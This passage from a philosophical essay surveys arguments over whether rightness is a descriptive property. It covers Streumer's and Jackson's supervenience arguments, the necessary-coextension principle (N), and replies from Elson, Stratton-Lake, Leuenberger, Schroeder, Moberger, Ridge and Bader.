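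Holism does not block the construction. Taking the book to Tom is right in world 1 and wrong in worlds 4 and 5. On the holist's view, the loan is a reason to do it in world 1, no reason in world 4, where Tom stole the book, and an outweighed reason in world 5. D* does not assign the loan a fixed valence, because each of its parts describes a whole context, including every enabler and disabler. Suppose a further fact would change the verdict in world 4, such as that the library has closed and its owners are dead. A world where this fact holds differs descriptively from world 4, and if the act is right there, D* includes a separate description of that world.

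D* also requires no formula for how reasons combine, since it lists the right acts without calculating which ones are right. A particularist can therefore accept that D* exists, because outside the toy example it is infinite and not something she would call a principle. D* exists even if right acts are shapeless, since the acts on a list need not resemble one another.

The same construction works for the property of being a reason. "Is a reason" relates a fact, a person and an act, so each description must cover all three and the world around them. The description for world 1 would include the fact that Maya borrowed the book as a reason for her to take it to Tom, and no description would include that fact as a reason in world 4. A holist can accept this list too.

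### Starting from a simple moral theory

Streumer's second argument does not use D*. An early version appears in *Why There Really Are No Irreducibly Normative Properties*, and he claims that it does not rely on supervenience. Suppose utilitarianism is correct and that, necessarily, an act is right if and only if it maximises happiness. The predicate "maximises happiness" is short and descriptive, and in this case it is necessarily coextensive with "is right". (N) would then imply that rightness is the property of maximising happiness.

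Holists do not believe utilitarianism, but Streumer thinks the result applies to them too, because he accepts this principle:

(W) The choice of first-order normative view can make no difference to whether normative properties are descriptive ones.

A first-order normative view is a view about which things are right, good and so on. Streumer's reason for (W) is that whether a property is descriptive seems to depend on its nature, not on which objects have it or what else is true of those objects. If rightness would be descriptive if utilitarianism were correct, and the choice of moral theory makes no difference to whether rightness is descriptive, then it is descriptive whichever theory is correct.

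Elson replies that the word "necessarily" in the statement of utilitarianism reintroduces supervenience. Some theories say that, necessarily, an act is right if and only if it has some descriptive feature F. If two worlds match in every descriptive respect, the same acts have F in both, so on such a theory the same acts are right in both. The theory therefore implies that rightness supervenes on the descriptive. Elson calls such theories "reduction friendly", and he argues that Streumer's argument can start from them because they have this form, not because they are simple.

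He compares them with two other theories. Simpler Utilitarianism is the view that, in the actual world, acts are right if and only if they maximise happiness. It is at least as simple as the original, but it implies nothing about other possible worlds, where acts might be right if and only if someone does them on a Tuesday. So it does not make "is right" necessarily coextensive with "maximises happiness", and (N) does not apply.

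The other theory, Completeness, is the view that every logically possible way of distributing rightness over descriptive properties occurs in some possible world. There would then be a world where all and only the acts done on a Tuesday are right, and a descriptively identical world where all and only the acts done on a Wednesday are right. If Streumer buys a coffee on a Wednesday in both worlds, his act is wrong in the first and right in the second, so if Completeness were correct, supervenience would be false.

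Elson thinks Streumer's best reply is that Completeness is not really a moral theory, perhaps because a moral theory has to tell us what would be right in other circumstances, or treat like cases alike. But Elson thinks this reply leads to a dilemma. If the requirements on moral theories exclude every theory that conflicts with supervenience, the argument assumes supervenience after all. If they allow some such theory, that theory can replace Completeness in the objection.

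Streumer could also reply that he need only suppose that one reduction-friendly theory is correct, because (W) then extends the conclusion to every other theory, including Completeness. This reply requires an unrestricted (W), which leads to a contradiction. If utilitarianism is correct, (N) implies that rightness is descriptive. If Completeness is correct, rightness is not descriptive, because descriptively identical worlds can differ in what is right. So if the choice of moral theory makes no difference to whether rightness is descriptive, rightness both is and is not descriptive. To avoid this result, Streumer must give up (N), restrict (W), or exclude Completeness in advance, and the obvious ground for excluding it is supervenience.

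Elson explains that (W) still seems true because a weaker principle is plausible, namely that whether rightness is descriptive cannot depend only on which things are right in the actual world. This principle is compatible with (N), but it does not help Streumer, because his argument needs a theory about all possible worlds. Given (N), a theory about what is right in every possible world can settle which property rightness is.

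Stratton-Lake accepts that there is something wrong with arguing from a theory of which acts are right to a conclusion about the nature of rightness. But he thinks it is legitimate to argue in the opposite direction, as G. E. Moore did in *Principia Ethica*. Moore claimed that a right act is unique in respect of value. He reasoned that it can't be the only valuable thing in the world, or have more intrinsic value than anything else, so it must be unique in producing the best outcome. He concluded that being right is producing the best outcome. If so, every theory on which an act can be right without producing the best outcome is false. Moore soon abandoned this definition, and it does not identify rightness with a descriptive property, but Stratton-Lake needs it only as an example of a legitimate way to argue.

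Streumer could answer that Moore's argument does not conflict with (W), because in it the correct moral theory depends on the nature of rightness, and not the other way round. But then (W) is too weak for his purposes. Suppose that if rightness is descriptive, this explains why some simple theory is true, and that if it is not, some more complicated theory is true. The nature of rightness would then not depend on the correct theory in Streumer's sense, but rightness would still be descriptive if and only if a simple theory were correct. To rule this out, (W) must imply that the nature of rightness and the correct theory cannot vary together at all, and Moore's way of arguing gives us reason to doubt that.

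Stratton-Lake also thinks that (W) fits badly with (N). Streumer defends (W) by saying that the nature of rightness determines whether it is descriptive. But the test in (N) is whether someone can construct a matching predicate, which seems to have nothing to do with the nature of rightness. This objection is weaker, because a matching predicate might show that rightness is descriptive without explaining why. In the same way, matching fingerprints can show that two suspects are the same man without being what makes them the same man.

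### Whether the normative supervenes

Streumer's third argument has the same structure as the argument from D*, but it starts from a narrower range of descriptive properties instead of everything true of a world. Stratton-Lake does not discuss it separately, because he thinks it faces the same objections. A narrower base makes the descriptions shorter and leaves out some irrelevant facts, such as the number of stars in distant galaxies. But it also makes the supervenience claim stronger, since fewer facts have to settle what is right. If the base included only what Maya does, for example, it would not distinguish world 1 from world 4. A holist who thinks that almost any fact could be a disabler has some reason to distrust any particular restriction of the base.

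Supervenience on everything descriptive is much harder to deny. *Supervenience and the Autonomy of Essence* (2024) quotes Gideon Rosen, who calls it "the least controversial thesis in metaethics". Several philosophers have nonetheless challenged it.

One way to deny supervenience is to treat basic moral principles like laws of nature. Many philosophers think that gravity could have been stronger than it is, although we can't change it. Someone might similarly think that promises could have had no moral force, even in a world otherwise just like ours. On this view, moral principles hold across some range of possible worlds, but not in all of them.

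Hattiangadi (2020), in *Moral supervenience*, gives a conceivability argument that two worlds could match in every natural respect and differ morally. It infers that such worlds are possible from the claim that we can coherently conceive of them. A convinced utilitarian and a convinced Kantian can describe the same case in full and still disagree about what is right, and neither seems to be contradicting himself. If both descriptions are coherent, the argument goes, each of them fits some possible world.

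In *Standing up for supervenience*, Streumer answers these challenges by arguing that if supervenience is false, two identical acts of torture in identical worlds could differ in whether they are wrong. We could avoid this conclusion by rejecting the inference from what is conceivable to what is possible. That inference is doubtful anyway, because people can seem to conceive both that an unproved mathematical conjecture is true and that it is false, although one of the two is impossible. Giving up the inference seems much easier than accepting the conclusion about torture.

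That comparison is fair to the conceivability argument but less decisive against someone who thinks of moral principles as laws. She can say that a world where torture is not wrong is as remote as a world without gravity, and that we find the first absurd because we never need to take it seriously. A non-reductive realist might also ask whether, if (N) and supervenience together lead to the conclusion that nothing is wrong, that conclusion is easier to believe than the denial of one of them. Stratton-Lake, for example, would sooner give up (N) than the belief that rape is wrong.

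In his 2018 review of Streumer's book, Robert Koons points out that some realists will not accept that there is a non-normative base. A follower of Aristotle or Aquinas may hold that every property has normative implications, since a human being ought to be a good human being and a plumber ought to be a good plumber. On this view, it makes no sense to say that the normative supervenes on the non-normative.

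Streumer can reply that "is a plumber" is still a descriptive predicate, because someone can understand it without drawing any conclusion about what plumbers ought to do. Koons objects that this distinction relies on conceptual entailment between predicates, which he does not see how to define without normative notions. Even if he is right, his Aristotelian does not escape D*, because the construction needs only a vocabulary without words like "right" and "reason". If being a plumber has normative implications, a complete description in that vocabulary will entail normative conclusions even more easily.

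Less obviously, the argument also assumes that what is possible does not vary from one possible world to another, as in S5, the standard system of modal logic. Without this assumption, some right acts might be impossible as things are but possible if things had been different, and D* would leave them out. Schmitt and Schroeder (2009) explore this way of resisting Jackson's argument in *supervenience arguments under relaxed assumptions* but, as Wielenberg reports, reject it.

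### Whether supervenience guarantees a matching predicate

In the toy example, supervenience guarantees that "is right" has a descriptive counterpart, because there are only three descriptions to join. Leuenberger argues in *Global Supervenience Without Reducibility* (2018) that supervenience does not guarantee such a counterpart in general. He grants that necessarily coextensive properties are identical, so his objection does not rely on rejecting (N).

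Kim proved that if a property supervenes locally, on the features of individuals and not just of whole worlds, it can be defined in terms of those features. But rightness does not seem to supervene locally on an act's ordinary features, since taking the book to Tom is right only if he is entitled to it.

Jackson and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker independently found a way around this problem. They treat facts about the rest of the world as properties of the act, such as being done in a world where Tom stole the book. If whole worlds that match descriptively also match morally, any two acts that share all these wider properties must be morally alike, and Kim's result seems to apply.

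Leuenberger identifies a hidden premise that Kim's result requires, namely that the properties in the widened base form a set. Some collections, such as the collection of all sets, are too large to be sets. In the infinitary language that Leuenberger uses, which is at least as powerful as the other standard ones, "or" can join the descriptions in any set, however large, but not those in a collection that is too large to be a set. He proves that the widened base is a set only if there is an upper limit on how many things a possible world can contain.

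He gives two reasons to think there is no such limit. First, a plausible theory of what is possible allows us to copy and recombine things freely, so for any number there is a world with that many duplicates of Tom's book. A limit on the number of duplicates would be arbitrary. Second, if there were a limit, it would be a necessary truth that there are fewer than some number of things. The familiar necessary truths that nobody could discover by reflection alone, such as that water is H2O, usually involve names or words for natural kinds. A necessary limit on the number of things would have to be a brute fact of a different sort.

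A simpler example shows why the size of a collection matters. Suppose we want to say that there are as many knives as forks on a table, using only "is a knife on the table", "is a fork on the table" and ordinary first-order logic. We can say that there are 17 of each, or that there are either 17 of each or 18 of each. To cover every case, we would need to continue through all the natural numbers, but ordinary logic allows only finitely many uses of "or" in a sentence. Infinitary logic allows infinitely many, but it faces a similar problem if worlds have no maximum size, because there are then too many cases to form a set.

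Leuenberger proves that a property or relation can supervene globally and still have no definition in his infinitary language. In his example, F-particles come into existence in a definite order, and so do G-particles. If the two sequences match exactly, each F-particle comes into existence at the same time as its counterpart among the G-particles. Otherwise, no F-particle comes into existence at the same time as a G-particle. The base contains only facts about which particles are of which kind and about the order within each kind. These facts settle which pairs are simultaneous, so simultaneity supervenes on them.

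But no formula in terms of these facts defines simultaneity. The vocabulary of the base never relates an F-particle to a G-particle, so a formula can only describe each sequence separately, and every formula is finite. Leuenberger shows that for each formula there is a world with two matching sequences so long that the formula has the same truth-value there as in a second world, which has the same sequence of F-particles but a shorter sequence of G-particles. Simultaneous pairs exist only in the first world, so the formula does not define simultaneity.

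The obvious response is to let "or" join collections of any size, but without restrictions this leads to a version of Russell's paradox. A statement that joined with "or" all statements that do not have themselves as a part would have itself as a part if and only if it did not. Leuenberger also considers restricted versions. If we may join such a large collection only once, we can't always replace a defined word with its definition. Doing so repeatedly, through a hierarchy of languages, introduces still larger sizes, and presumably there are worlds of those sizes as well.

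We could instead let the language quantify over relations. Two particles are then simultaneous if and only if some relation pairs off the two sequences in order and holds between these two particles. Leuenberger objects that simultaneity is itself one of the relations quantified over, so the definition may fix what the word refers to but does not reduce simultaneity to anything else. A reductionist might not be troubled, since the definition explains simultaneity in terms of the two sequences. But the definition works only for this example, and Leuenberger sees no way to turn it into a general argument that whatever supervenes is definable.

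It is unclear whether rightness resembles this kind of simultaneity. Leuenberger admits that opponents of reduction still have to make the resemblance plausible. Nothing in the examples of stolen books and malicious pleasure suggests that whether an act is right depends on comparing endlessly long sequences. But he thinks we have no reason to restrict moral properties to worlds with our laws of nature, a restriction that might have limited how many things there could be. Holists also cannot easily grant that only a limited range of facts could ever matter. They do not object to D* if it exists, but if it doesn't, their view makes it harder to show that a smaller predicate would do.

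Leuenberger advises reductionists to rely on local supervenience, with a carefully specified base that forms a set. A narrower base, like the one in Streumer's third argument, could help, provided that two acts that share every property in the base must also match morally. But Leuenberger warns that our intuitions about such claims usually come from intuitions about whole worlds. The argument from utilitarianism also has an advantage, because "maximises happiness" covers worlds of any size, but it still depends on (W). If right acts were distributed in a way that no descriptive predicate could match, rightness would supervene without being descriptive on Streumer's definition, and (W) would again conflict with (N).

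### Brown's argument from redundancy

Campbell Brown offers a version of the argument that requires neither D* nor (N). He calls a property redundant if we don't need it to distinguish possible worlds. Given supervenience, any two worlds that differ in what is right also differ descriptively. If rightness were a further, non-descriptive property, it would be redundant, because we could tell every pair of worlds apart without it. Brown thinks we should posit only as many properties as we need to distinguish possibilities, and concludes that all ethical properties are descriptive.

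Wielenberg replies that this maxim would settle other disputes far too quickly. If a necessarily existing God believes all and only truths, then being true and being believed by God are each redundant, so Brown's maxim would refute traditional theism. It would also refute the view that conscious experiences are distinct from the brain states that necessitate them. Brown later restricted the maxim to simple properties, those not built out of others, but Wielenberg thinks the same examples count against the restricted version. He adds that philosophers who believe in irreducible moral properties offer other reasons. Michael Huemer thinks we can see intuitively that some events are good, and David Enoch thinks we can't deliberate about what to do without assuming that there are normative truths. Brown defended his position again in *Still No Redundant Properties*, but his appeal to economy has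 little force against Huemer or Enoch unless he can show that their reasons are bad.

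## Realist replies about when two predicates name one property

Non-reductive realists can grant that supervenience is true, and that D* applies to all and only right acts in every possible world, without granting that rightness is a descriptive property. Most of them reject (N) and hold that "is right" and "is D*" ascribe two properties that always occur together. Others accept (N) but reject Streumer's definition of a descriptive property, and hold that the one property both predicates ascribe is not descriptive.

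### Counterexamples to (N)

Critics usually argue against (N) by citing pairs of properties that seem different even though, necessarily, the same things have them. In *Hume's Dictum and Metaethics*, Moberger (2019) sorts these examples and defends the best of them against Streumer.

A weak reply comes from Russ Shafer-Landau, who says that being identical to a property and being necessarily coextensive with it seem to be different relations. This example can't refute (N). If the two relations always hold together, then necessarily coextensive properties are always identical, so (N) is true. If one sometimes holds without the other, the relations are not necessarily coextensive, and (N) does not imply that they are the same.

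Derek Parfit's example avoids this flaw. Two is the only even prime number and the positive square root of four. Everyone agrees that two has both properties in every possible world and that nothing else has either. But the first property concerns two's place among the primes and the second its relation to four, so they seem to be different ways for a number to be. Jonas Olson, who defends an error theory about morality, adds properties that nothing could have, such as being a round square and being an even prime larger than two. Neither predicate is true of anything in any possible world, so (N) implies that they ascribe the same property.

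Streumer replies to Parfit that "two is the positive square root of four" states an identity. Because "the only even prime number" and "the positive square root of four" both refer to the number two, he thinks both predicates ascribe the property of being the number two. Moberger answers that two phrases can refer to the same thing even if the corresponding predicates ascribe different properties. David Lewis wrote both *Convention* and *Counterfactuals*, so we can pick him out as the author of either book, but writing one is not the same property as writing the other. The comparison is imperfect because Lewis could have written one book without the other. Moberger's better answer is to change the predicates to "is an even prime number" and "is a positive square root of four", because sentences with these predicates are clearly not identity statements.

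Streumer replies to Olson that properties are ways objects can be. No object can be a round square, so there is no such property, and it makes no sense to ask whether two non-existent properties are the same. Moberger thinks a realist could instead say that the property exists but nothing can have it. On Peter van Inwagen's theory, for example, a property is something we can assert of a thing, truly or falsely, and we can falsely assert of a table that it is a round square. Parfit's revised example is harder for Streumer to answer, because it doesn't depend on a theory of impossible properties. Streumer can still insist that being an even prime and being a positive square root of four are the same way for a number to be, but few people will find this obvious.

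Streumer also suggests that realists who, like Dancy, remain unmoved by his arguments may find these examples convincing because they confuse properties with concepts. Moberger replies that this diagnosis needs independent evidence. When error theorists say that our moral intuitions merely project our emotions, they usually add an evolutionary account of why our ancestors came to do this. Streumer has no comparable account of why we would see two properties where there is only one.

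Streumer's other argument is that without (N) there would be too many properties. If having three sides and having three angles are different properties of a closed figure, being a triangle might be a third, and having six half-sides and six half-angles a fourth. Moberger suggests that a realist could limit their number by counting properties as identical if and only if nobody can distinguish them conceptually. "Is a triangle" and "is a closed figure with three angles" would then probably ascribe the same property. But being water and being H2O would be two properties of the same stuff, which many philosophers will find harder to accept than Streumer's view of triangles.

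In his review of Streumer's book, Robert Koons proposes a criterion between these extremes, on which properties are identical if, necessarily, the same things explain them and they explain the same things. Being a triangle explains why a closed figure has interior angles that add up to 180 degrees, and not the other way round, so these are two properties. Suppose that Maya's act of returning Tom's book fits D1, the part of D* that describes it. The act is D* because it is D1 and because of the logical law for "or". It is right because it is D1 and, according to the realist, because of a moral law. These explanations differ, so by Koons's criterion being D* and being right are different properties.

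A reductive realist will answer that there is no separate moral law to mention, just as no separate law makes H2O count as water. So a realist who already believes in separate moral laws can use Koons's criterion to reject (N), but the criterion gives no one else a reason to believe in them.

Reductive realists may also have reason to reject (N), however. Moberger asks us to suppose that, necessarily, God commands all and only the acts that maximise happiness. Utilitarians and divine command theorists would still disagree about what makes those acts right. But (N) implies that maximising happiness and being commanded by God would be the same property, so the two sides would be citing the same right-making property in different words. This objection, if sound, applies whether or not rightness itself is descriptive.

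### Schroeder on how many properties there are

Schroeder objects to the theory of properties behind arguments like Jackson's. On the coarsest theory, for every set of possible things there is a property that all and only its members have, a claim Schroeder calls "existence". There is also at most one such property for each set, which he calls "uniqueness". Existence guarantees that a descriptive predicate like D* ascribes a property, and uniqueness guarantees that this property is rightness.

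Schroeder argues that if both claims are true, properties can't tell us what things have in common. Take four things: two red squares, A and B, a blue square, C, and a red circle, D. A and B are much more alike than C and D. But each pair belongs to exactly four sets of these things:

- A and B belong to {A, B}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, C, D}.
- C and D belong to {C, D}, {A, C, D}, {B, C, D} and {A, B, C, D}.

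Given n things, any two are both members of 2ⁿ⁻² of the sets that can be formed from them. If each set corresponds to exactly one property, every pair shares the same number of properties, so no two things have more in common than any other two.

A defender of the coarse theory could say that some sets, such as the set of red things, mark real resemblances, while arbitrary sets do not. This reply is reasonable, and it lets him keep both existence and uniqueness. But it also means that sharing a property no longer guarantees a resemblance. Even if the predicate D* ascribes a property, that does not settle whether right acts resemble one another descriptively.

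Schroeder prefers to reject both existence and uniqueness. In his view, A is a red square partly because it is red and partly because it is square, so being a red square is a complex property with redness and squareness as parts. If properties have parts, two properties can have different parts and still belong to the same things. For example, a thing is red if and only if it is either red and square or red and not square, but on Schroeder's view redness could be a simpler property than the one built by joining these alternatives.

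Streumer tries to rely on uniqueness without existence. He assumes for the sake of argument that "is right" ascribes a property and uses (N) to infer that "is D*" ascribes the same one, so he does not need every set to have a property. Schroeder replies that (N) itself implies existence. Because Streumer lets nameless objects serve as their own names, for any set of possible things there is a predicate that lists its members one by one. This predicate is necessarily coextensive with itself, so (N) implies that it ascribes a property.

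This would refute Streumer's own error theory. If it is impossible for anything to be wrong, "is wrong" and "is a round square" are both true of nothing, in every possible world. (N) then implies that they ascribe the same property, so there is a property of wrongness, though nothing could have it.

Streumer qualifies (N) in a footnote to avoid this problem. Schroeder considers this qualified version, which he calls (N\*), and a stronger version, (N&), which he constructs on Streumer's behalf.

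| Principle | Content | Schroeder's objection |
|---|---|---|
| (N) | Two predicates ascribe the same property if and only if they are necessarily coextensive. | It implies that every set of possible things has a property, which refutes the error theory. |
| (N\*) | If two predicates both ascribe a property, they ascribe the same one if and only if they are necessarily coextensive. | It leaves open whether the predicate D* ascribes a property at all. |
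| (N&) | If a predicate ascribes a property, every predicate necessarily coextensive with it ascribes that property too. | It supports the argument, but there is no clear reason to believe it without believing existence. |

(N\*) allows a realist to say that "is right" ascribes a property and that "is D\*" is merely a long predicate that happens to fit the same acts. (N&) rules this out. But if the existence claim is false, "is D\*" may ascribe a property only because "is right" does. Rightness would then mark a real division among acts and give the long list its unity. Schroeder says that this view is very close to the non-reductive realism that Graham Oddie defends. So even if (N&) establishes that the two predicates name one property, it doesn't much threaten someone who thinks rightness explains why the items on the list belong together.

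### When every property is descriptive

Streumer counts a property as descriptive if a descriptive predicate can ascribe it. Moberger reports that Dancy and Nicholas Sturgeon have both questioned whether defining natural properties in this linguistic way picks out the right ones. Schroeder objects more specifically that, with the resources Streumer allows, the definition makes every property descriptive, even if supervenience is false.

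To see how, suppose that supervenience is false. Worlds 1 and 2 are exactly alike in every ordinary descriptive respect, and Maya returns Tom's book in both, but her act is right in world 1 and wrong in world 2. No ordinary description can separate the two acts, so D* can't be built. But we can call her act in world 1 "a" and construct a list of individuals instead of descriptions:

1. "Is identical to a in world 1" contains no normative vocabulary, so it is a descriptive predicate. It is true of Maya's right act and false of her wrong one.
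2. For each other right act in any possible world, there is a predicate of the same kind. Where the act or the world has no name, it serves as its own name.
3. Joining all these predicates with "or" gives a descriptive predicate that is true of an act if and only if the act is right.
4. By (N&), if "is right" ascribes a property, this predicate ascribes it too. So rightness is descriptive on Streumer's definition.

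The same steps work for any property. Schroeder concludes that the definition is too permissive to describe the disagreement between reductive and non-reductive realists.

He also gives a shorter construction, which does not require nameless things to serve as their own names. Let o be the first occasion on which anyone thought of wrongness. The predicate "has the property that someone actually thought of on o" contains no normative word, yet it ascribes wrongness. The requirement of non-accidental ascription in Streumer's 2025 definition may rule this out. If people in another possible world used the same words, "actually" would refer to their world, where someone may have thought of a different property on o. But we could replace "actually" with a name for our world, and the predicate would then ascribe wrongness whoever used it.

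Streumer could respond by banning names for particular acts, worlds and occasions, so that only general features count. This would make D* depend on supervenience again. It would also keep supervenience from being trivially true, as it would be if "is identical to a in world 1" were descriptive, since no two worlds would then be exactly alike descriptively. But he would still need a way to include descriptive properties that no language has a word for. If nameless properties may serve as their own names, a nameless normative property could too, and would then count as descriptive. To exclude it, we would need to know what makes a property normative rather than descriptive without relying on its name, which is what Streumer's definition was supposed to explain.

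Schroeder notes that a permissive definition need not worry someone who ultimately wants to defend the error theory, since it only makes their argument depend more on the case against reductive realism. The combined argument then depends more on step 3, which can't be true if every property is descriptive in this sense and right acts share no descriptive pattern.

### Granting (N)

Stratton-Lake thinks that a non-reductive realist can accept (N) and D* without giving up anything important. If "is right" and "is D*" ascribe the same property, we have learned that one property has two names. When astronomers discovered that Hesperus is Phosphorus, they learned that there was one planet where people had believed in two, but that discovery did not show what sort of planet it was. Similarly, he argues, we do not learn what sort of property rightness is by learning that a descriptive predicate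 names it. Given Streumer's definition, it does follow that rightness is descriptive, but Stratton-Lake takes this as a reason to reject the definition.

The discovery that water is H2O told us something about the nature of water. Chemists investigated samples of water and found that they all had the same composition. Only then could anyone conclude that "is water" and "is H2O" are necessarily coextensive. Jackson and Streumer reason in the opposite direction, from the necessary coextension of two predicates to the nature of the property.

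Stratton-Lake proposes that we investigate rightness as we investigated water, by asking how right acts are alike. If they all share a descriptive property, rightness may be that property. If they have only their rightness in common, then the property that both predicates name is rightness, and it is not descriptive.

Stratton-Lake argues that if rightness and being D* are one property, neither is more fundamental than the other, just as Clark Kent is no more fundamental than Superman. He therefore rejects the argument that acts are right in virtue of their descriptive features, so the descriptive is more fundamental and the shared property must be descriptive.

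He supports his view with an example from Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian. Sidgwick compared the pleasures of eating, art, philosophy and company, and could find no sensation common to them, only a relation to what is desirable. If pleasure is by definition desirable feeling, then the descriptive predicate "is pleasant" and the normative predicate "is a desirable feeling" necessarily apply to the same feelings. But if pleasant feelings resemble one another only in being desirable, the one property that both predicates ascribe is normative and not descriptive.

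This example depends on two doubtful assumptions. If "pleasant" means "desirable feeling", anyone who calls a feeling pleasant is already evaluating it, and Streumer could say that "is pleasant" was never a descriptive predicate. Sidgwick also defines pleasure slightly differently, as a feeling that an intelligent being who has it at least implicitly apprehends as desirable. How someone regards her own feeling is arguably a psychological fact, so on this definition all pleasures may resemble one another descriptively. But Stratton-Lake's main argument does not need the example, because it rests on the difference between naming a property and knowing what its instances have in common.

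### Whether "or" creates a resemblance

Jackson is willing to say that, if nothing simpler turns up, rightness is the disjunctive property that D* describes. Right acts would then share the descriptive property of fitting one or another of the descriptions. Stratton-Lake tests this idea on the predicate "is either green or square", which is true of both a green circle and a red square, by asking whether the two are alike in being green or square.

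If two things are alike whenever they share a property, and being green or square is a property, then a green circle and a red square are trivially alike in being green or square. Stratton-Lake therefore adopts a stricter test from Paul Audi. Two things are alike in being F only if the first, insofar as it is F, resembles the second, insofar as it is F. Insofar as the circle is green or square, it is just green, and insofar as the red square is green or square, it is just square. Greenness does not resemble squareness, so the two are not alike in being green or square.

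Some lists do cover things that are alike. Things that are scarlet, crimson or any other shade of red resemble one another, as do equilateral, isosceles and scalene triangles. But they are alike in being red or in being triangular, and neither of these is a disjunctive property. If right acts resemble one another descriptively, something besides being on the list should likewise make them alike, and D* does not show whether anything does.

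Stratton-Lake also argues against disjunctive properties on the ground that we never need them. The circle's greenness is enough to make it true that the circle is green or square. This argument fits badly with his acceptance of (N). He takes the property that a predicate ascribes to be whatever makes the predicate true of a thing. So if being D1 is enough to make it true that Maya's act is D*, "is D*" seems to ascribe being D1 to her act rather than rightness, and then (N) is false. He would do better to rely on the argument from resemblance alone.

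### How holism helps the realist

Stratton-Lake appeals to pluralism like that of W. D. Ross, on which different features make different acts right, so nothing guarantees that all right acts resemble one another descriptively. Holism, which he does not appeal to, makes such a resemblance even less likely. If only a few descriptive features mattered and each always counted in the same direction, right acts might be alike in having a favourable balance of those features, even though the features differ from act to act. Holists deny that there is a fixed set of features that work this way. Returning the book to Tom when he owns it looks very much like returning it when he stole it, but the first is right and the second wrong. Saving a drowning child is also right, though it looks very different from returning a book.

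In the combined argument, holism is meant to support the conclusion that there is no property of rightness, but here it helps a realist keep that property. If right acts lack a descriptive resemblance, Stratton-Lake can say that rightness is not descriptive even though D* names it, and the lack of resemblance does not settle whether rightness exists. But holism only makes a resemblance less likely. As the example of bluffing showed, a feature can change its valence according to a single descriptive rule, and right acts would then be alike in satisfying that rule.

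The reply therefore depends on which moral theory is true. Stratton-Lake accepts that if simple utilitarianism were correct, all right acts would be alike in maximising happiness, and rightness could be that property. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, do not make irreducibility depend on whether there is such a pattern. Someone who takes the same view of rightness, and also thinks that a simple descriptive property might necessarily belong to all and only right acts, must reject (N).

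### Why the two properties never come apart

If a realist rejects (N) and says that rightness and being D* are two properties, it is natural to ask why no possible act has one without the other. Accepting (N) does not really avoid the question. Stratton-Lake can say that no act has one without the other because they are the same property, but D* is a list of descriptions, and rightness is not identical to fitting any one of them. He still needs to explain why every possible act that fits D1, one of those descriptions, is right.

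Ridge (2007), in *Anti-Reductionism and Supervenience*, develops this challenge. He thinks supervenience is true because of what normative words mean. Someone who says that Hitler's acts might not have been wrong in a world otherwise just like ours does not fully understand "wrong". But the meaning of normative words shows only that if there are any normative properties, they supervene. An error theorist can agree and add that nothing meets this condition. Realists still have to explain how a property distinct from every descriptive property could meet it.

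Expressivists have an easier task. On their view, we use normative language to decide what to do and to recommend acts on the basis of their descriptive features. If we recommended an act and condemned another exactly like it, we could not be recommending the first on the basis of its descriptive features. Expressivists can therefore explain why people who use normative language treat like cases alike, without having to explain a link between two kinds of property.

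Realists often reply that other properties supervene without being reducible. Many philosophers think that mental properties, for example, depend on physical ones without being identical to them. Shafer-Landau offered an explanation meant to cover both cases. He said that a particular set of descriptive facts always constitutes a moral fact, just as a pencil's molecules constitute the pencil, so moral facts can't vary unless the descriptive facts do. Constitution is not identity, since a lump of clay may constitute a statue without the statue constituting the lump.

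Ridge replies that this doesn't explain supervenience unless facts that constitute a moral fact in one world must do so in every world. David Robb, who has a similar theory of the mind, can answer the corresponding question because he thinks each instance of a mental property is an instance of a physical property, and nothing can fail to be identical to itself. Shafer-Landau can't say this, because he distinguishes constitution from identity. Ridge reports that Shafer-Landau has since given up his own explanation, mainly because constitution alone doesn't explain supervenience.

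Ridge also thinks the explanation conflicts with holism. Suppose the fact that watching television would be pleasant constitutes a reason to watch it. If whatever constitutes a reason does so necessarily, this fact must be a reason wherever it holds, even when the pleasure would be sadistic, which holists deny.

A holist can reply by distinguishing the reason from what constitutes its being a reason. Maya's reason to return the book is that she borrowed it. A larger set of facts, including Tom's ownership of the book and the absence of any disabler, may constitute the fact that this is a reason. That larger set could necessarily constitute a reason even though the loan by itself does not. So Shafer-Landau's explanation is compatible with holism, though it still needs a defence of the claim that constitution is necessary.

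Dancy explains supervenience differently. A feature that makes an act wrong in one case may not do so in another, because the cases differ in some other way. But if all the non-moral features are held fixed, he says, no such difference can arise, so the same features are reasons and the verdict must be the same. Ridge objects that this assumes what it is meant to explain: "You cannot explain supervenience by stating it." This seems right, though Dancy does make some progress. If reasons determine verdicts, we can explain supervenience by explaining why the same non-moral facts always provide the same reasons. But a sceptic who doubts that moral differences require non-moral differences will also doubt that the same non-moral facts always provide the same reasons.

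### Bader on two kinds of grounding

Bader, in *The grounding argument against non-reductive moral realism*, argues that realists who reject (N) need to do more, and he offers an answer that also bears on the demand for an explanation. He agrees that necessarily coextensive properties can be distinct, but he thinks they must differ in the world and not just in our words or concepts. For example, "being red and square" and "being square and red" are worded differently but name the same property.

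His initial proposal is that properties differ when different facts ground them. One fact grounds another if the second holds in virtue of the first. In the example of five worlds, the right acts fit D1, D2 and D3. Let g(F) be the set of all the collections of basic features that can ground property F, and let D1, D2 and D3 stand for the features that these predicates list. Then:

g(rightness) = {D1, D2, D3} = g(being D*).

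The features in D1 make Maya's act in world 1 right. They also make it D*, because an act fits the list by fitting one of its descriptions. So the same features ground both properties, and on the initial proposal rightness and being D* are identical. A realist who rejects (N) and distinguishes properties by their grounds instead is therefore still committed to a reduction.

Koons's criterion suggests adding moral laws to the grounds of rightness, which would give the two properties different grounds. Bader thinks adding them is a confusion. When we infer "q" from "p" and "if p, then q", the rule of inference is not a third premise. When a stone breaks a window, the laws of physics are not a second cause. Similarly, he thinks moral principles govern how descriptive features make acts right, without being among those features.

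Instead, he argues that the features in D1 ground the two properties in different ways. They ground being D* metaphysically, through the general principles for "and" and "or", and rightness normatively, through moral principles. Properties are identical only if the same features ground them through the same kind of grounding. Rightness and being D* are therefore distinct, and the difference between them is in the world. Their shared grounds also explain why they occur together.

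Moberger doubts that grounding is a good general test of whether properties are identical. The nature of the number two presumably grounds both its being an even prime and its being a positive square root of four, so the initial proposal has as much trouble with Parfit's example as (N) does. Moberger does not discuss whether distinguishing kinds of grounding would help, but it is hard to see what the different kinds would be in arithmetic. A realist could reply that she needs only a sufficient condition for properties to be distinct, and that a difference in kind of grounding is one.

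### Conditions and moral principles

Holism gives Bader a second way to separate rightness from D*. On the holist's view, on condition that Tom owns the book, the loan grounds the property of being an act that Maya has some reason to do. Bader represents this as the ordered pair ⟨the loan, Tom's ownership⟩, with the ground first and the condition second.

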